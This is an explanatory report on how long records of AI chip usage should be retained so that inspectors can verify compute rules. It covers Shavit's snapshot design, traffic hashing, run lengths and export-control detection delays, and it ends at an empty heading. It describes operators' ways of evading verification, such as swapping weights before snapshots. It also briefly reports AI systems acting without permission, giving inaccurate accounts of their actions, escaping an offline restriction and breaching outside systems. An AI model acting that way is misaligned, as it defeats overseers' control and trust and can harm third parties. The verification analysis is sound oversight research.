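# How long AI compute usage records should be kept

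## What AI compute usage records are and what a retention period must cover

AI compute usage records are stored accounts of what an AI chip or a cluster of chips did, including which chips ran, for how long and on what kind of work. They range in detail from hourly totals, like those cloud companies already collect for billing, to copies of a chip's memory at a given moment. An inspector (a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor) uses them weeks or years after a computation to check whether the operator, the party that ran the chips, followed a rule on AI development. The retention period is how long someone must keep the records for this check. It must last until an inspector has reason to ask for them, because records deleted before then can't be used.

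### Chips, FLOP and training runs

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or one of Google's TPUs, is a processor designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks and to exchange data quickly with thousands of similar chips. A gaming card is not considered an AI chip, mainly because its links to other cards are slow. Neural network arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second at its rated peak. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

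Lawmakers use FLOP as a rough stand-in for how capable a model may be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about twelve days to do that much computation at peak speed, and longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its peak. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures self-reported by developers, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

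Watching a data centre from outside does not reveal what a model is being trained for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) observes that training a model for public benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The finished weights are also hard to police, because anyone who has them can copy them undetectably. The training run is conspicuous, but once it ends, only records of it remain. The stakes are higher still between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same.

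### Totals, signatures and traffic hashes

Cloud companies already hold the simplest kind of record. They log chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network use, and Ansari rates this kind of logging as deployable today. The logs are incomplete because each company sees only its own machines, and a firm that owns its chips gets no cloud bill. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that auditors check how much computing capacity cloud providers allot to their customers. They rate the idea as new to export enforcement and of medium effectiveness, and they note that the general US export recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs.

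A billing total is only as trustworthy as the company that recorded it. A signed compute account moves the counting into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a meter counts clock cycles or some other indicator of activity, and the chip signs the reading with its own private key. An inspector who already has the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that device and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot tell from it what the chip was computing.

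*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which can use either kind of total. The data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the inspector verifies it, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7 million, 200,000 remain. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2.8 million chip-hours even at peak speed, so the remainder is too small to complete one in a single month, but an operator who diverted that much every month would finish the run in the fourteenth. To rule that out, the inspector needs the accounts for all fourteen months, or at least the remainder from each.

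*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at the edge of the data centre instead. Taps on every cable to the outside world capture the traffic, and a device computes hashes of it. A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. If only a few inputs are possible, however, someone can hash each one and look for a match, so the device has to hash the traffic in large enough pieces. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic "for as long as the agreement requires", which for 100,000 chips could mean storing more than a thousand petabytes a year, on the paper's deliberately pessimistic estimate.

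Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and for each one the operator must produce the underlying data in a secure facility that repeats the computation. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one false record. The method works only while the operator still has the original data, because without it the inspector has nothing to compare the hashes to.

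### Shavit's snapshot design

Shavit's paper introduced the idea of logging chip activity so that an inspector can reconstruct a training run afterwards, and most later proposals build on it or respond to it.

Usage records start on the chip. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights and updates it throughout the training run. At random moments, the firmware, which is the chip's built-in control software, briefly pauses the work and saves a copy of that slice, called a weight snapshot, to storage that the operator controls. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could replace the real weights with harmless ones just beforehand. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot. It either writes the hash to memory on the chip that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector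 trusts, in which case the chip waits for a receipt before resuming work.

A snapshot of part of a model's weights is of little use on its own, so the operator must also keep a training transcript. This consists of the run's settings (including its random seed), the training data in order of use, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training is nearly deterministic, so rerunning it from the true transcript should closely reproduce the snapshot. Shavit thinks it is plausible that an operator would find it very hard to fabricate a different transcript that also reproduces the snapshot, though nobody has proved this.

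The inspector then draws chips at random from a registry of owners, checks each serial number, reads out the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. For every hash, the operator hands over a matching transcript, also hashed. The operator then supplies the real data to a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of machines that both sides have reason to trust. The cluster retrains a few segments of the run, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and tests whether the result is close to the later copy. It also checks whether the operator complied with the rule, so the inspector learns the outcome without seeing the data.

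The number of chips an inspector must sample depends on how likely each one is to hold evidence of a violation. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the legal threshold don't prove a violation, since the operator might have stopped there, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in use has a 1 − e^(−T/10) chance of taking at least one in T days, or 95% for 30 days. With a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the second half of a run twice that size would occupy about 3,800 H100s if completed in those 30 days. If the operator owns 100,000 H100s, a chip drawn at random has a 3.6% chance of holding a snapshot from that half, and a little over 60 draws a month give a 90% chance of finding one. Shavit's own table lists 771 draws a year, or about 64 a month.

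Shavit's design requires the operator to keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because an inspector cannot tell from a single slice of weights which kind of run it came from. Inspections are continuous, and the inspector's deadline is a number of days after the run ends. The operator stores each transcript until the inspector has dealt with it, which could take weeks. The design does not provide for a suspicion that arises two years later about chips that nobody sampled.

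### What exists and what still needs research

Systems can now store training states and commit to their hashes, at least when they don't face a determined adversary. *AFTUNE*, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), saves intermediate states while a provider fine-tunes a model, gives the customer their hashes, and lets the customer choose afterwards which layers and training steps to check. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a proof of concept that signs and hashes the record of a whole training job, so far for classification and regression on tables and images. Shavit considered a stronger adversary, possibly a state, that might spend more on forging a training transcript than the original run cost. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tests that catch such forgeries as an open problem.

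The chip side is further behind. H100s already contain counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power, but Ansari explains that these were designed for debugging and that anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Ansari lists tamper-resistant metering among the mechanisms that need research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips would hold against a determined state. The traffic-hashing device is also still a design, although its components are on the market.

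Methods for telling training apart from other work have advanced faster. Ansari reports classifiers that are 95% accurate in cooperative clouds but have not been systematically tested against operators who disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) claims the best result so far for monitoring that is robust to evasion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses a sensor around the chip's power supply. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It compares new readings with an earlier recording of the declared work, so an operator who secretly trained during that earlier recording could avoid detection. An inspector who relies on such a sensor would want these baseline recordings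 kept as well.

A rule written today can therefore rely on billing totals and on whatever operators log for their own use. It can also require hashes of training transcripts, although a determined forger could get around them. For other records, Scher and Thiergart's 2024 view that the vast majority of verification methods first need years of research still seems about right.

### Four choices and one sum

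Any retention rule has to specify when the period starts, how long it lasts, how much detail to keep and who holds the records. The proposals differ on these points. Shavit counts from the end of the run. If the period instead started when each record was created, records from the first day of a six-month run would expire half a year before those from the last. Baker and colleagues suggest that the period could be short, "perhaps days", for very sensitive data such as medical records or users' prompts, especially when checks turn up no discrepancy. Totals are inexpensive to keep for years, but inspectors can't use them to determine what a run was for. They can use snapshots and transcripts for that, but these contain an operator's most valuable secrets. There is more agreement about who holds the records. Shavit and Cankaya's group both leave the originals with the operator and give the inspector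 hashes. The choices also constrain one another, since a hash that the inspector keeps for five years is of little use if the operator may delete the original after one.

For the length of time, a simple sum will do. Take a record from the first day of a run, and count its retention period R from that day:

**R = L + G + D + I**

L is the length of the training run. G is the release gap, the time between the end of training and the model's first public appearance. D is the detection delay, the time from the first outward sign of a violation (usually the model's first public appearance) to the day someone able to act suspects the violation. I is the time the inspector then needs to secure the records, for instance by obtaining a preservation order (an instruction to stop deleting them).

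The retention period must reach back to the first day of a training run, because that day's records are the oldest ones the inspector needs. A FLOP total is wrong if the early weeks are missing. Shavit also wants the inspector to confirm that a run began from random weights, since an operator could otherwise pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped.

As a hypothetical example, if the run takes 3 months, release follows 6 months later, suspicion arises 12 months after release, and securing the records takes 1 month, then R is 22 months. If the retention period starts at the end of the run, 19 months gives the same protection, and if it starts at release, 13 months is enough, as long as nobody may delete records before the period starts. Using a cautious value for every term gives a very cautious total, because four long delays seldom coincide.

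D is the easiest term to get wrong. A figure for how long wrongdoing stays hidden may be measured from the violation itself, and a violation during training happens before any release. Such a figure already includes the release gap (G) and, if the violation began on the first day, the whole run (L). In the example, 21 months pass between the first day and the suspicion. Using 21 for D while keeping L and G gives a total of 31 months, which counts nine months twice. The correct total is D + I, which is 22 months as before. If the violation happens partway through the run, such as on the day it crosses a FLOP threshold, only the time from the first day to the violation needs to be added to D + I. The same method applies to a model that never appears in public, so G drops out and D is measured from the violation.

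## How long training runs last and when their models appear

Of the four delays in the retention sum, the length of a training run has the most public data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists training times for notable models going back to 2010. The best-known large language models of 2023 and 2024 took about three months each. Developers have disclosed few run lengths since then, and two of the four recent ones in the table below come from outside Epoch's list. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, estimates about 90 days on 4,096 chips once the setup works. *MAI-1*, a page of engineering notes, calculates that Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 run took 510 hours, or 21 days, based on Microsoft's statement that it lost 51 hours, or 10% of the total, to failures and slowdowns.

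| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 90 |
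| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | about 6 × 10²⁴ | about 21 |

(The compute figure for MAI-Base-1 is a rule-of-thumb estimate, at six FLOP for each weight in use and each token, a word or part of a word, that the model reads.)

The size of a training run does not reliably predict its length. Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but finished in slightly less time because it used more and faster chips. EXAONE 4.0 is the smallest model in the table and took the longest. An operator with few chips may need half a year for a run that a large company would finish in weeks. For example, Epoch lists Falcon-180B, trained by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, at 180 days.

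A separate Epoch AI analysis covers 38 frontier language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI found that their training time grew by about 1.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. On that trend, a frontier run in late 2026 would last about seven months, far longer than any recent run in the table. Two years of such growth would have turned GPT-4's 95 days into roughly 180, but Grok 3 took 90. One pair of models isn't enough to reject a trend fitted to 38, but it suggests treating seven months as possible rather than typical.

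### The economic limit on run length

Epoch expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about 8.6 months (uncertainty interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, that would happen around May 2027 (uncertainty interval August 2025 to September 2029).

The reasoning comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Imagine a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date T and has to choose a day S on which to buy chips and start. Starting early gives the chips more time to work. Starting late means better chips for the same money. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S), and this is largest when

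**T − S = 1/g**

The best length for a run, in years, is 1 divided by the continuous yearly rate of improvement. With the paper's estimate of 0.281 for chips alone, it is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, since a run generally has to keep the methods it started with. Epoch's newer figures are a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar and a threefold one in algorithms. As continuous rates, these are about 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40 and give a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Most of the uncertainty is about algorithms, where Epoch's interval runs from twofold to sixfold a year.

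Growing budgets also give developers a reason to wait before starting a run, and including them in the 2022 calculation lowered the limit on run length to 6.5 months. Epoch leaves budget growth out of its main estimate because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation in May 2026 that allows for these added chips and gives a limit of 10.2 months, using the older growth rates.

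Developers don't appear to have made this calculation for past runs. Across 95 runs of known length, the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, so developers got about half the computation per dollar that they could have had. Shorter runs did not tend to use better chips than longer runs from the same year, which they would have done if developers were trading time against chip quality. The trade-off also seldom arises, because new generations of chips come out every year or two and a developer who waits another month will usually end up with the same chip.

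Sevilla and colleagues argue that the limit applies even if developers do not plan this way. In their view, many companies start runs at different times, and in any quarter the company whose run is closest to the best length will release the largest model. Companies that train for much longer will fall behind, whatever their reasons. This seems to me a fair reason to treat the limit as a rough ceiling for companies competing at the frontier, but it is little help in estimating how long a typical run will last.

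This limit does not apply to every developer. Epoch's list includes two runs longer than 8.6 months, OpenAI Five at 296 days and DreamerV3 at 272, although neither is a language model. Competition also doesn't limit how long an operator trains if their aim is to stay hidden. Someone who trains slowly on diverted chips, as in the fourteen-month example above, accepts a worse model for a lower chance of being caught. For an openly competing company, three months is therefore a reasonable typical value for L, and nine months is a cautious one. A rule meant to catch hidden runs should allow for at least 14 months, the top of Epoch's interval.

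### From pretraining to release

The table's figure for MAI-Base-1 covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the later stages. After pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, Microsoft continued training on 3.55 trillion more, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. It then made three specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts: one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft trained a single model on the specialists' outputs, then gave it a short final round of reinforcement learning.

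A rule that counts from "the end of training" therefore has to specify a stage. In the retention sum, the months of later training can count toward either L or G, as long as each day is counted once and the two terms together cover the period from the first day of pretraining to the model's appearance.

GPT-4 is the standard example of a long gap between training and release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it was used internally for roughly six months. Adding a 95-day training run gives about nine months from the start of training to launch.

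These gaps seem to have shortened since then. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in 2025, though Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI may have started its own testing earlier. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Because the February version was an early one, internal use may well begin before training ends.

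OpenAI probably released GPT-5.5 a month or more after pretraining ended. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have it ready in "a few weeks". Pretraining may have ended some time before the news got out. OpenAI released the model as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Competition is one likely reason for the hurry. GPT-5.4 was only six weeks old at the time, according to Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026).

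For models that are released, one to three months is a plausible value for G today, and the six months GPT-4 took is a cautious one. These examples all come from companies that wanted to sell their models soon. A developer with a reason to hold a model back could take much longer.

### Why release is an unreliable clock start

Even an ordinary release can have several dates. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and opened access through its own servers the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a given kind of user can run it. An eleven-day gap hardly matters if records are kept for years. Mythos Preview is a harder case because Anthropic gave it to a small group of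 cybersecurity partners and had no plans for general release. If the retention period starts at "public release", it might never begin for that model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It dropped the plan in late September after internal tests in which the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Mint's headline calls this a pause, but Moon (2026) describes a cancellation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. An operator whose retention period starts at release would have to guess whether the release was paused or cancelled. On 17 November, OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Romanian news report, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026). If OpenAI built it on the same base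 as GPT-6.1, the training records for GPT-6.1 are also records of how a released model was trained.

Inspectors may also have questions about a model that is still in training. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around that restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Investigators would want the run's records whether or not OpenAI releases the model.

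*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models are never released outside the company that developed them. This may become more common. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. That is a small sample of opinion, but one participant described a commercial motive that already applies. A company can train a large base model and never release it, because it is expensive to run and competitors could copy its abilities by training on its answers. The company instead uses it to train cheaper models and sells those, so the largest training run has no release date.

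A model's release can extend the retention period for its compute records, but it shouldn't be the only event that starts the period. If it were, the rules would also have to ban deletion before release, and the records of an abandoned model would have to be kept forever. Counting from the last day of training avoids this, provided the period allows for the gap between the end of training and release.

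### Reused base models and cumulative compute

The last day of training can be hard to determine because many new models are older ones with more training. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that earlier GPT-5 models reused an older base. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the pretraining behind GPT-5.4 would have been at least a year old when that model launched in March 2026.

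This matters a great deal for a rule about cumulative compute, which adds up all the training that went into a model, but little for a rule about single runs. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is cumulative and counts pretraining, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and including the provider's later development of that model.

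Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by its developers' estimate, so a model of that size could be trained with another 3.3 × 10²⁴ before reaching the threshold. Suppose a provider pretrains such a model from January to March 2025, resumes training in the spring of 2026, and crosses the threshold on 1 May. The oldest relevant records would then be sixteen months old, and any gap before release or delay in detection would make them older. If the operator could delete records after a year, an inspector would find only the spring 2026 training, about a third of the total, and the model would appear far below the threshold.

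Under a cumulative rule, L has to run from the first day of pretraining to the last day of any training that builds on it. No fixed number of months is sure to be long enough, because a provider can return to an old base model at any time. One solution is to restart the retention period for the base model's records whenever someone trains further from its weights. Another is for the inspector to check and sign the base model's compute total soon after pretraining, so that the signed total can still be used after the detailed records are gone. Under the second solution, though, nobody could later use those records to check what the training data were.

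Either way, each run's record has to state which saved weights the run started from, or nobody can tell which totals to add. A rule on cumulative compute also has to specify whether a model's total includes the training runs of other models whose outputs it was trained on. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, was trained on the outputs of three specialist models, each with its own training run.

### Most records concern experiments

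Final training runs take up a small part of the computing that AI companies do for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and other work.

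These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP may differ because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Spending is probably the better guide to the volume of records, because companies usually pay for chips by the hour and a log of chip activity also grows by the hour, whether or not the chip is busy. On these figures, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of a developer's research records would concern something other than a final run.

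The basic records of large experiments need to last as long as those of final runs, because the two can look much alike. Microsoft AI went through five generations of its base model before settling on MAI-Base-1. It trained the second on 4,096 chips and the fourth on 8,192, the same number it used for the final version. An inspector who had only chip-hours could not tell which of these runs produced the model that Microsoft kept. An operator who wanted to hide a final run could therefore log it as an experiment.

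## How long violations take to come to light

An operator who logs a final training run as an experiment may go unsuspected for years. The detection delay, D, has to allow for that, but rules on AI compute are too new for there to be data on it. US export control cases are the nearest substitute. Officials have published dates for many of them, including several about AI chips, and violators often use false paperwork about where hardware is and who uses it, as a dishonest operator might.

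A retention period should be long enough for somebody able to act to suspect a violation. The inspector can then have the records preserved, so the period doesn't need to cover the rest of the case. Official announcements often leave out the date of the first suspicion, though they nearly always give the date of the penalty, which usually comes much later.

Both delays in the table run from the first violation, so each includes the release gap (G) as well as D. A dash marks an unknown date. The charges against Lui, Liaw, Ho and their co-defendants are allegations.

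| Case | First violation | Last violation | First known suspicion | Outcome | Years to suspicion | Years to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE: US goods to Iran | January 2010 | March 2016 | 2012 | $1.19 billion, March 2017 | 2 to 3 | 7.2 |
| Cadence: chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | February 2015 | April 2021 | September 2020, inside the company | over $140 million, July 2025 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
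| Seagate: hard drives to Huawei | August 2020 | September 2021 | – | $300 million, April 2023 | – | 2.7 |
| Applied Materials: chipmaking machines to SMIC | November 2020 | July 2022 | – | $252.5 million, February 2026 | – | 5.3 |
| Lui: AI servers to China | 2023 | 2024 | – | arrest, October 2026 | – | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Liaw and two others: AI servers to China | 2024 | 2025 | – | charges, March 2026 | – | 1.2 to 2.2 |
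| Ho and three others: AI chips to China | October 2024 | January 2025 | before November 2025 | arrests, November 2025 | about 1 at most | 1.1 |
| Hsu: AI chips to China | October 2024 | May 2025 | before October 2025 | guilty plea, October 2025 | under 1 | 1.0 |

### Discovery and penalty in the export cases

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department that it had broken US law from January 2010 through March 2016. The Commerce Department began investigating after Reuters reported in 2012 on ZTE's contracts with Iran's largest telecoms carrier, according to *China's ZTE to plead guilty, settle with U.S*, a news story reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The violations therefore went on for two to three years before they drew suspicion, and for about four years afterwards despite the investigation. The charges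 also included obstructing justice, according to the Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*.

The Cadence case has the longest delay in the table, though its length depends on whose suspicion counts. Cadence is a Californian company that sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015, the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about it the same day. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, employees of the Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the customer's real name only in Chinese characters.

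So some employees knew within months, but they were the people committing the violations, and some of them earned commission on the sales. Cadence dropped the alias as a customer in September 2020, after its legal team had spotted the warning signs, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). That was five and a half years after the first violation, and even then the company did not report itself. A Justice Department court document mentions a letter of about 2 November 2021 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. This is the first government contact with a known date. Such a letter tells a company that it needs a licence for certain sales, and doesn't prove that officials already suspected the earlier ones. If they did, their delay was 6.7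 years from the first violation.

In measuring the detection delay for a compute rule, a violation should not count as detected just because a participant knows about it, since participants have no interest in keeping the evidence. A compliance officer's suspicion should count only if the officer can stop the deletion of records and has reason to. The Cadence case also shows that records can survive but be altered. In October 2019, one employee told another to recall a weekly email and send it again without its reference to the Chinese army. If an outsider had held a hash of the first version, the change would have been easy to prove.

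Regulators took years to penalise Seagate and Applied Materials, although neither was hiding much. A new rule on sales to Huawei took effect on 17 August 2020, and in September Seagate announced that it would keep selling. Its only two competitors had publicly said they would stop, so anyone following the industry could have suspected Seagate within a month or so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) lists 429 violations over the following year and came out two years and eight months after the first one.

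According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, Applied Materials moved part of the assembly of its machines to South Korea and wrongly concluded that the machines no longer counted as American under the rules. The bureau knew that the company dealt with the customer in the violations, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, because the company applied for more than 100 licences to supply it between 2020 and 2022. The settlement, which Applied Materials (2026) announced on 11 February, came more than five years after the first violation.

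Cases that companies report themselves can take just as long to reach a penalty. Miller & Chevalier describe a 2025 settlement under the rules against joining foreign boycotts, over 2019 conduct that the company had disclosed voluntarily. The German company Bosch also disclosed its own violations of a rule that dates from 2020, and BIS fined it in June 2026. Using the time to penalty as D would overstate the delay in these cases, possibly by years, because the companies disclosed the violations before they were penalized.

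### The AI-chip prosecutions

The AI-chip cases are more recent and have moved faster. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips from October 2024 to May 2025. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Investigators must therefore have suspected something within a year of the first export.

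The case of Hon Ning Ho and three others is roughly similar. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges two completed exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, so officers suspected the group before the arrests in November 2025. The delay was about one year counting from the first alleged export, or 26 months counting from the start of the alleged conspiracy in September 2023. The same choice of starting point arises for a compute rule, because an operator may plan a run and buy chips for it long before any training that breaks the rule.

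In another case, Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro tipped off the authorities after three people tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, according to The Daily Signal. The deal had failed by February 2024. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026) reported that prosecutors announced charges on 25 March 2026. If the tip came at about the time the deal failed, the authorities suspected a violation almost immediately and spent the next two years building the case.

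NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the alleged shipments by Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer, to 2023 and 2024. He was arrested on 1 October 2026, and it is not known when anyone first suspected him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the prosecutors' evidence includes a purchase order for 27 servers, a packing list for their shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an alleged accomplice wrote that all 27 had gone on to China. Papers from those shipments would have been roughly two to four years old at the time of the indictment. If everyone involved had deleted such papers after a year, prosecutors would have had much less evidence.

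### How quickly AI companies noticed their own incidents

Three AI incidents from 2026 came to light within months:

- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of it in August, six to eleven weeks later, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests. The breaches went back to April, so the oldest was three to four months old.
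- Confirmation of an incident in a May test of Google's Gemini came around 19 September, about four months later.

All three came to light by or through the companies themselves, and none was a concealed breach of a compute rule. They can't show how long a determined operator could keep a secret, but they do suggest a lower limit, since even a company with full access to its own logs and no plan to deceive may need two months to notice what its system did. A 30-day rolling buffer (storage that overwrites its oldest records) would have lost the June activity before OpenAI knew to look for it.

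Unlike the dates for the other two incidents, the Medicare dates also distinguish when the operator found out from when an inspector would have. OpenAI could preserve its records from August, but an inspector who relied on being told could not have acted until September. If the operator holds the records and might be at fault, it is safer to count D until the inspector knows.

### Why known cases understate the delay

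Averages over known cases understate how long violations take to come to light, because they leave out violations that are never discovered. The law adds to this bias. US authorities generally have five years from an export-control violation to start a case, so a violation that stays hidden for longer may never appear in the figures.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a hidden violation has the same chance of coming out in the next month however long it has already been hidden. The true mean is *m* years, and prosecutors charge nothing that surfaces more than *T* years after the violation. The share that never appears is then e^(−T/m), and the mean delay among the cases that do appear is

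**m − T / (e^(T/m) − 1)**

If violations take five years on average to come to light and the limit is five years, then e^(−1), or 37%, of them never appear among the known cases. The mean for the known cases is 5 − 5/1.718, or about 2.1 years. A regulator who relied on that average would think violations came to light more than twice as fast as they do.

| True mean delay | Violations that never appear | Mean delay in known cases |
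|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 37% | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 61% | 2.3 years |
| 20 years | 78% | 2.4 years |

The right-hand column changes little. In this model, known cases can't take more than 2.5 years on average to come to light, however well violators hide. An observed mean of about two years is therefore nearly useless for distinguishing a true mean of five years from one of twenty.

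In practice, the five-year limit is not exact. Cadence's first violation was ten years old when the company agreed to plead guilty, partly because it had agreed to pause the limitation period. But prosecutors need time to build a case, so a suspicion that arises after four and a half years may already be too late.

Two bills in Congress would give the authorities ten years. *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), from Rep. Ryan Mackenzie's office, argues that the current limits can stop investigators from fully uncovering long-running schemes, but gives no figure for how long they stay hidden. In the model above, a ten-year limit would raise the observed mean delay from 2.1 to 3.4 years and cut the missing share to 14%, even if people hid violations just as well as before. Anyone comparing delays before and after such a law would have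 to allow for this effect.

The AI-chip cases are also too recent to show long delays. The licence requirements behind them began in October 2022, so by October 2026 no violation of them could have stayed hidden for more than four years. If violations take five years on average to come to light, as assumed above, only a third of those committed in October 2024 would have done so two years later, after an average of 11 months. In both Hsu's case and Ho's, the first export was in October 2024, and a plea or arrests followed about a year later. Delays that short could mean that detection is quick, but they are also what we would expect if most such violations were still hidden.

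The export cases may overstate the problem for an enforcer in one way. Cadence exported its tools at least 59 times, and an agency that has lost the evidence for the first export can still punish the last. Under a FLOP threshold, however, losing the early records can leave the inspector with no case.

### Choosing D for compute rules

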